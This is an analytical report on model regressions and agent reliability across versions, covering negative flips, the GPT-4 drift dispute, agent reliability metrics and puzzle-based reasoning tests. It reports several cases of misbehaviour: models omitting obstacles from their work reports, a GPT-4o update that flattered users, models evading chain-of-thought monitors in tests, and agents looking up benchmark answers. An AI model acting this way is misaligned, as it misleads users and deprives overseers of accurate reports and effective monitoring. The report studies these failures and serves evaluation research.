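Accuracy also rose, from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors of any kind, including negative flips. Yan and colleagues adjust for this by dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated. By that measure, Llama's negative flips fell from 52% of the expected rate to 41%, a cut of about a fifth, so much of the 40% reduction came from the model making fewer errors overall. The remedy did little where the old version was very weak. From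 Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it cut negative flips on school mathematics by only 2% and lowered accuracy by three points.

Both remedies require training the new model with access to the old one. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't do that, but it might send risky requests back to the old version if it could identify them. Sheng and Lu tested possible warning signs, including the new version's confidence in its answer and several measures of how differently the two versions processed the same text.

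No signal worked across all tasks and updates, but some worked well in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, the new version was less confident of a lost answer than of a kept one in 82–85% of random pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Confidence was much less useful on MATH, at 57–68%. Differences between the versions added information on MATH for three of the five updates and often helped on programming tasks.

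These figures depend on knowing which of the old version's answers were right. Without that knowledge, confidence on MMLU-Pro dropped to 59–63%, little better than guessing. Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version in three cases. Only one showed a clear overall gain, of 1.8 points on 164 programming tasks, or about three tasks. Switching back also loses some of the new version's correct answers to questions the old one got wrong.

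### The dispute about GPT-4 in 2023

The most public argument about a model getting worse began in July 2023, when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4. The first version of the study asked each snapshot whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The accuracy of GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model, rose from 7.4% to 86.8%, according to the German broadcaster DW. Many users already believed that GPT-4 was declining, and they took the study as proof.

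The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered yes would get full marks. They then tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 classified almost every number as prime, and the June version classified almost every one as composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction.

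Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots were about equally bad at the task and were mostly guessing. The March GPT-4 often listed the divisors to check, but then skipped the divisions and answered that none of them worked. They distinguished capability, what a model can do, from behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat for each update, whereas regular fine-tuning can change behaviour drastically.

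Chen and colleagues revised the study to use 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score is about what a model would get by calling every number composite. Its March score seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, since 84% is far better than guessing.

The difference probably comes from the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor removed every number with a divisor below 30, so that the last digit could not be used to identify composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would score about 84%. The March GPT-4 may not have worked this way, but its score is not evidence that it could do more.

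Another task in the revised study is better evidence about ability. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as with 13, which becomes 10 and then 1. Accuracy fell from 83.6% for the March snapshot to 35.2% for the June snapshot. Although the prompt told the model to think step by step, the June snapshot wrote ten characters per answer, compared with about 2,160 for the March snapshot.

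When Chen and colleagues left out the instruction to work step by step, the March snapshot scored 27.0% and the June snapshot 32.0%, so the two were about equally good at answering without writing out steps. The June snapshot did worse on the original prompt because it didn't write out the steps as instructed. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that behaviour had changed, although the experiment can't show how well the June snapshot would have done if it had written them out.

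Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to the programming test. The June GPT-4 had started adding explanatory text around its code, and the first version of the study counted such answers as failures because they would not run as written, without checking whether the code itself was correct.

Chen and colleagues were still right that the service had changed in ways that mattered. If a company's software ran GPT-4's code directly, its product would have broken, regardless of the model's ability. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes make it hard to build reliable products. OpenAI said that month that most measures had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as Scientific American reported.

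The argument from pre-training is weaker now than in 2023. Today's reasoning models get much of their problem-solving skill from reinforcement learning, so a change in post-training could plausibly remove an ability as well as hide one.

### Why particular models got worse

The GPT-4 dispute suggests checking whether a different instruction restores the old performance, which would indicate a change of behaviour rather than a lost ability. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports a recent decline of this kind. The two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the models were evidently able to report the obstacles but often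 didn't. This is easier to fix than a lost ability, but it could harm anyone who trusts a model's report and never learns that the file was missing.

Other declines happen because training that improves one thing makes another worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon found that it flattered them and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The new version did well on the usual tests before release, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release.

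OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini made up answers more often than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Yet o3 also gave more correct answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, both right and wrong. It attributed o4-mini's result to the model's smaller size, since smaller models store less information about the world.

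A count of negative flips could miss o3's decline entirely, because the usual scoring gives no credit for either "I don't know" or an invented date of birth. A model can switch from the first to the second without losing a point, though the invented date is much worse for users. Tests that subtract marks for wrong answers would reveal the change.

Greater ability can make a model harder to monitor. Developers read a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, in tests that explicitly told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simple tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks.

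GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading such monitors in some tests, according to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026). GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in other aspects of safety. It made fewer misleading claims about its own abilities, and OpenAI found it significantly more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

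Sometimes answers get worse even though the model hasn't changed. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer documents, affecting 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally made the model produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. The third was a hidden error in the software that translates the model's calculations for one type of chip, and it interfered with the choice of the next token.

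The three faults were hard to diagnose because they overlapped and affected different users at different times. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Such a fault looks the same to a user as a worse model, but it is irrelevant to whether successive versions become more capable, because repairing the servers restores the old performance.

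A real loss of ability is harder to establish because doing so requires ruling out these other explanations. The fall in factual recall between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 Think is a reasonable candidate. Olmo 3 had new pre-training on a different mix of text, which may have led it to store fewer rare facts. But reinforcement learning also changed how the model answers, and the published scores don't separate the two effects.

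The newest supposed decline is in judgment about research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, asking a model to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test includes only their strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimated that people agree with the experts' choice 77% of the time. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. In November, Sarah Wang ran the test on newer models and found that two scored near 50%, the level of guessing, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

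These results are weak evidence of a decline. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases. Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range, and it was the highest among about twenty models, so luck probably helped. The November models may not have lost any ability, because the August scores hardly established that any model had this kind of judgment. The two rounds do suggest that large gains in mathematics and programming between versions have not yet brought a clear gain in choosing between research proposals.

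## Whether models succeed every time, not only on average

A model's answers can vary from run to run. Someone who can try several times and recognise a correct answer loses little by this, but a company that lets a model issue refunds unsupervised needs it to be right on every run. Researchers use a different measure for each case. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

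pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A model with a 90% success rate has a pass@5 of 99.999%, since it misses only if all five runs fail. Its pass^5, which requires all five runs to succeed, is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To reach a pass^5 of 90%, it would need a success rate of about 98%.

Those figures are for a single task and can't be calculated from a benchmark's average score. A model that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 90% on both pass@5 and pass^5. A model with a 90% chance of solving each task has the same average, but its pass^5 is only 59%. The first model is easier to work with, because its owner can find out which tasks it fails and give those to someone else. Real models fall in between, as GPT-5 did on METR's two-hour tasks.

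### The Princeton reliability study

The most detailed work on this problem is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University. It tests agents, which are models connected to software that lets them take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. The February 2026 version covered 14 models. The final version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 15, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

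The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent plays an airline's customer-service representative, talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or cancel bookings. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the random choice of tokens, but results can still vary because of tiny rounding differences on busy servers. They also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, the agent stated how confident it was that it had succeeded.

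The group borrowed its idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It has four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, tool failures and format changes | accuracy under the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
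| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The formula for consistency covers only the results, but the full consistency score also includes the agent's steps and resource use. Overall reliability is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this mean because an average could hide a rare disaster.

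Predictability combines two properties, calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it assigns higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. An agent that assigned 80% confidence to every task and succeeded on 80% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check.

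### What improved and what did not

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability did. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Results were similar across companies, so the problem doesn't seem specific to one developer.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and so did compliance with rules. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 4% of tasks. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Most agents also coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions still made many of them less accurate.

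Consistency of results improved little. The highest consistency score on the tracker is 0.87, and GPT-5.5 scores 0.71. With five runs, a task with mixed results loses either 0.64 or 0.96 of a point, depending on how the runs split. The most consistent agent therefore had mixed results on roughly 14–20% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 on roughly 30–45%. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a problem in more ways and doesn't always use the same one. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

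Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it showed no clear gain and got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination score, averaged over the two benchmarks, is 0.54, close to the 0.5 that random confidence would give. Someone who reviewed only the answers this agent was unsure about would miss many of its mistakes.

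Consistency also depends heavily on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has a full consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

### Problems with the measurements

The first version of the study had a mistake in its formula for consistency of results. The formula divided the variance of a task's results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, then subtracted the ratio from 1. But it used the sample variance, which is meant for estimating the variance of a wider population and is 5/4 as large when there are five runs. For any task with mixed results, the formula therefore gave 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the software replaced with 0. As a result, the overall score was the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. A task that an agent solved four times out of five scored the same as one it solved three times out of five.

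Four readers independently pointed this out, and the group switched to (2p − 1)². A task solved four times out of five now scores 0.36, and one solved three times out of five scores 0.04. *New Paper*, a summary of the first version by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave scores from 30% to 75% on this measure. The tracker now shows scores from 55% to 87%. Part of the difference must come from the partial credit, so the early figures made agents look less consistent than they were.

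The group also found that agents could open a file containing GAIA's answers, and that in many cases they went straight to a website hosting a copy of the benchmark. Some of the accuracy in the first version may therefore have come from looking answers up. Another fault made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. An agent that fails a task five times out of five counts as perfectly consistent on it, so this fault would have raised consistency scores while lowering accuracy. The final version fixes these problems.

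The measures that Rabanser and colleagues describe as independent of accuracy still partly depend on it. If an agent's average accuracy is a, its consistency score can't be lower than (2a − 1)², which is 0 at 50% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Very weak agents also benefit. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on 17% of tasks but scores 0.80 for consistency of results, better than GPT-5.5, because it fails most tasks every time. Predictability also depends on accuracy, since an agent that claimed to be certain on every task would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

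A reviewer of the first version on PREreview, a site for open reviews of unpublished papers, praised the work but asked whether the measures overlap. They do overlap with accuracy. Across the tracker's 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so the more accurate agents are nearly always the more reliable ones by this measure. The study does support the claim that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy, but even that needs care. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80% and reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, but robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and is already between 0.84 and 0.99, so it has little room to rise and would lag behind accuracy however much the agents improved.

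The reviewer also objected to weighting the measures equally, relying on agents to report their own confidence, and having a language model judge how serious violations were. The final version concedes that the choice of measures is subjective and that the language model judge has reliability problems. The study used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and τ-bench had only 26 tasks, so each task counts for almost four percentage points.

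The final version also answers the objection that reliability will improve on its own as models become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly reliable, but current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two models with the same accuracy can fail very differently. In the summary, they estimate that for high-stakes work without supervision, an agent would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that accuracy. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

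The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The tracker is a good guide to models up to mid-2026 but a weak guide to current ones, because it has no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

### Small changes to an instruction

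People constantly ask for the same thing in different ways, and running the same prompt several times doesn't test for this. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on such variation, using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". The researchers had a language model write nine variants of each prompt and counted a model as successful only if it met the requirements in all ten versions.

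GPT-5 did best, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% when it had to pass all ten versions of each prompt, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 61.6% to 27.9%. Rewording accounts for only part of GPT-5's drop. Of the nine variants, three are paraphrases, three add a requirement, and three change the original requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". GPT-5 passed the original and all three paraphrases 90.4% of the time.

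The drop is also smaller than it would be if GPT-5's failures were unrelated. With a 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would then pass all ten only 66% of the time, by the formula for pass^k. It actually passed all ten 78.4% of the time, so its failures were concentrated in certain groups of prompts. Most of the drop comes from requiring ten successes, which would lower any imperfect model's score.

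Newer models were generally steadier, particularly compared with older models from the same developer. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, passed all ten versions of a prompt 71.0% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Llama 3.1 of the same size. More accurate models weren't always steadier, though. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, ranked 17th among the open models on the original prompts but 7th on passing all ten versions.

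The researchers also asked two small Qwen models to predict whether they would follow a given prompt. The models' stated confidence was barely better than chance, with discrimination scores of 0.55 and 0.52. A simple statistical model using their internal activity from before they began to answer scored 0.76 for both. That activity therefore contained some information about coming failures that their stated confidence didn't convey. This may not hold for large models, which are better calibrated.

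### How success falls with the length of a task

Long tasks put the same demand on a model as repeated runs, if every step has to go right. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, built a simple model on this idea. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. The chance of success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

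chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't always complete a two-day task by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of finishing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both days' work.

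To find the horizon for another success rate p, set 0.5^(t/h) equal to p and take logarithms:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The task length is 0.322h for p = 0.8 and 0.0145h for p = 0.99. An agent with a one-hour horizon could therefore do 19-minute tasks at 80% reliability but only 52-second tasks at 99%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the 0.322 that Ord's curve predicts, given the noise. If the curve is right, it suggests that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

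People didn't fit the curve. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would give them a 0.4% chance of success at 12 hours (Ord gives 6.25%, apparently an arithmetic error). They actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their errors, or that the data may mix people of different ability, with the strongest succeeding on most of the long tasks.

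Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant rate by allowing the failure rate to change during a task:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as in Ord's model, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, typically between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, compared with 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord to withdraw the constant rate in February 2026. He takes about 0.6 as typical for AI agents in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

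With a lower k, agents do better than the original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, but worse on shorter tasks, where people want high reliability. The table compares both versions with METR's measurements. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
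| 50% horizon, measured | 59 minutes | about 12 hours |
| 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 19 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 80% horizon, k = 0.6 | 9 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 80% horizon, measured | 15 minutes | a little over 1 hour |

The constant rate is far too optimistic for Opus 4.6, but METR's estimate of the model's 80% horizon may be somewhat too low. METR fits a curve that treats success on very short tasks as almost certain. Models sometimes fail these tasks, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Fitting other reasonable curves also raised recent models' 80% horizons, by up to 100%.

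The falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents recover from their mistakes. METR records whether an attempt succeeds, not when the agent goes wrong, so Hamilton inferred the failure rate from tasks of different lengths. Some tasks are probably easier per minute than others, and Ord had already pointed out that averaging over easy and hard tasks makes the failure rate appear to fall as tasks get longer, even if it is constant within each task.

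Successive versions seem to have changed h much more than k. Hamilton found no link between k and the size or strength of a model. METR's own curve likewise predicted results on unseen tasks best when all models shared the same steepness. Newer models do become more reliable at a task of fixed length. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at a one-hour task half the time, whereas one with a 12-hour horizon and k = 0.6 would succeed 86% of the time. But the 99% horizon reaches a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon if the failure rate is constant, and about ten doublings after it if k is 0.6. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found, the delay would be nearly two years in the first case and three years in the second.

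Those delays depend on which curve is right at the extremes, and METR's data can't show which. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit about equally well, and each is the better fit for seven models, but according to Ord the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, while METR's collection had about 230.

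## Errors on easy problems and on altered versions of familiar ones

A language model may solve an olympiad problem and then miscount the letters in a paragraph. Limiting such a model to easy work does not make it safe to use without checking its answers. People usually assume that anyone who can solve a hard problem can solve an easier one of the same kind, and they extend this assumption to language models when deciding which answers to check. METR's time horizon involves a similar assumption, since it treats tasks that take people less time as easier.

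### Errors where people expect none

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this assumption on 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten came from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open scientific project. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, solve anagrams, name cities near other cities, answer science questions from basic to graduate level, and do practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers phrased each type of question in 15 ways.

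They also asked people how hard the questions were and converted the answers into a scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of 35, and unscrambling "ngiotuq" into "quoting" has a difficulty of 50. Most of the people were not experts, so the scale reflects what an ordinary user would expect.

The study looked at three properties besides accuracy. Difficulty concordance is the extent to which a model's errors fall on questions people consider hard. Avoidance is any response that doesn't answer the question, such as a refusal. Stability is how consistent the results are when the phrasing changes.

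Newer and larger models gave more correct answers and were more stable across phrasings, although some phrasings still caused problems. Accuracy fell as human difficulty rose, so people's expectations were of some use in predicting errors. But the models still made errors in almost every range of easy questions. The main exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions.

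Avoidance nearly disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. Wrong answers can become more common this way even as accuracy rises. Suppose an old model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a new one answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The new model is more accurate but gives 15 more wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues found that people asked to check answers often accepted wrong ones as correct, even on questions they knew to be difficult.

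The study's results are less negative than its title suggests. Much of the avoidance in the oldest models was text that failed to answer the question, because those models had not been trained to follow instructions. Losing that kind of avoidance did not make later models less cautious. When later models avoided a question, they more often gave a reason, which Zhou and colleagues count as an improvement.

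The study also can't show how reasoning models behave, because it left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and its newest model was a 2023 version of GPT-4. Writing out an addition digit by digit may let a model catch a carry it would miss if it answered at once. But wrong answers still replaced non-answers in at least one reasoning model. On questions about public figures, OpenAI's o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also more wrong ones.

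### How altered tests work

A model that gets easy questions wrong may be solving the hard ones from memory. To check, researchers take a familiar problem and change the names, the numbers or a rule, while keeping the reasoning it requires. A model that works the answer out should do about equally well on both versions, so researchers take a lower score on the altered one as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns.

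That reading is safe only if the altered problem is no harder than the original, and one way to check is to compare people's scores on both. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition, has new problems every year. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Thinking* that people scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while language models scored lower. The 2025 exam was apparently not harder, so the models may have trained on the 2024 problems.

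The size of the drop can mislead too. A model that fails both versions shows no drop, and one that falls from 95% to 80% shows a larger drop than one that falls from 30% to 25%, though it does better on both versions. Some tests have no original version to compare with. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models reason about imaginary worlds, such as one in which smartphones never became popular. GPT-5.5 did best, with 64.6 points out of 100. Without a comparison, this could mean that models fall back on facts about the real world, or that the questions are hard and the marking strict.

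### School mathematics and trivial puzzles

Two tests from 2024 were based on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. For one of them, GSM1k, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than 1,000 new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some model families, including Phi and Mistral, scored several points lower on the new problems, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets. Memorised questions therefore inflated some scores, but they don't explain the success of the best models.

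GSM-Symbolic, by Mirzadeh and colleagues, kept the original problems but changed the numbers and, in some versions, added irrelevant information. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports that both changes lowered the scores of common models. The drop from changed numbers is the better evidence of memorisation, because irrelevant information makes a problem harder for anybody.

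In 2025, Malek and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, gave later models similar problems. A program generated new word problems and added sentences about people irrelevant to the question. Reasoning models such as o1 still made more errors as the problems grew longer. They sometimes overlooked a sentence they needed or got one step wrong and carried the mistake forward. Because the problems were new, the models could not have memorized the answers, so the failures most likely came from small errors that added up.

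The same study tested whether models could count how often a letter occurs in a paragraph, which is harder for them than it looks because they receive tokens rather than letters. A paragraph counted as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeded, a generous standard. GPT-4o solved 15% of the longer paragraphs and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved 100%, so o1 seems to have removed an error that people had found especially embarrassing. But DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 solved 0%, so reasoning at length was not enough. In a related test that required counting six different words, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0% and the ordinary version 25%. Even o1 fell below 40% when counting three or more words in very long paragraphs.

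The most revealing part of the study uses "unpuzzles", well-known puzzles with a small edit that makes them trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The puzzle is whether they can all end up the same colour.

The chameleons can't all become one colour. Each meeting changes the three counts by −1, −1 and +2, which all leave the same remainder when divided by 3, so two counts that start with different remainders will always have different remainders. The counts 13, 15 and 17 leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2, so no two of them can ever be equal. If all the chameleons had one colour, the other two counts would both be zero, and therefore equal.

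The unpuzzle changes the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15. Now every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. The models did well on the original puzzles but often failed the trivial versions, apparently because they repeated the reasoning for the famous originals.

Malek and colleagues then rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting, keeping the logic the same. For example, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams, with equal numbers of Spurs and Arsenal supporters. Every model did better on the rewritten version. This comparison is more convincing than a drop in accuracy between an original problem and an altered one, because both versions are equally trivial and differ mainly in how closely they resemble a famous puzzle. The models could do the reasoning but were misled by the resemblance. This is a danger in practice, for instance when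 a contract differs from the standard form by one important word.

### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

The best-known argument about such failures began in June 2025. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, including Mirzadeh and others from the GSM-Symbolic team, gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

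Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of different sizes, with 25 attempts at each size. On small puzzles, models did as well or better without extra reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium ones, but beyond a certain size accuracy collapsed to almost zero with or without it. As puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop problem-solving skills that generalise.

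Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that, by his account, Claude Opus mostly wrote. He raised two main objections. The first was that some models had cut their answers short, writing that they would stop listing moves to avoid making the answer too long, and the scoring program counted this as a failure. The second concerned River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without leaving certain people together. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the models still received zero for not solving it.

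The second objection is correct that the original test included unsolvable items. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined two of the puzzles, notes this too. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed River Crossing even with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves, and usually made a mistake by about the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that models saw fewer River Crossing puzzles in training because they are rarer on the web than Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Lawsen answers that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule while other puzzles require search. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

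The objection about length is weaker than it first seemed. Lawsen's first draft assumed that models had to write out every intermediate state, but he corrected this after readers pointed out that the models list only the final moves. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for eight disks needs about 2,600 tokens and one for 12 disks about 41,000, while the limit was 64,000. The models' accuracy collapsed on puzzles whose solutions would have fit well within that limit. Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models stopped early without being cut off by the limit.

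Simple slips can't account for the whole collapse either. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the 31 moves for five disks on 95% of attempts and had the same chance of a slip on every move, it should have completed the 255 moves for eight disks about 66% of the time. But the solutions in its reasoning were almost always wrong from eight disks on. Another plausible cause is that the model began stopping early as the puzzle grew.

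Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the puzzle for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. This shows that the models had the method, and that their difficulty was in carrying out a long procedure by hand. They hadn't necessarily reasoned their way to the method, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and the program is all over the internet. That the models already had the method also weakens the Apple team's striking finding that putting it in the prompt didn't help, since they would gain nothing from reading it again.

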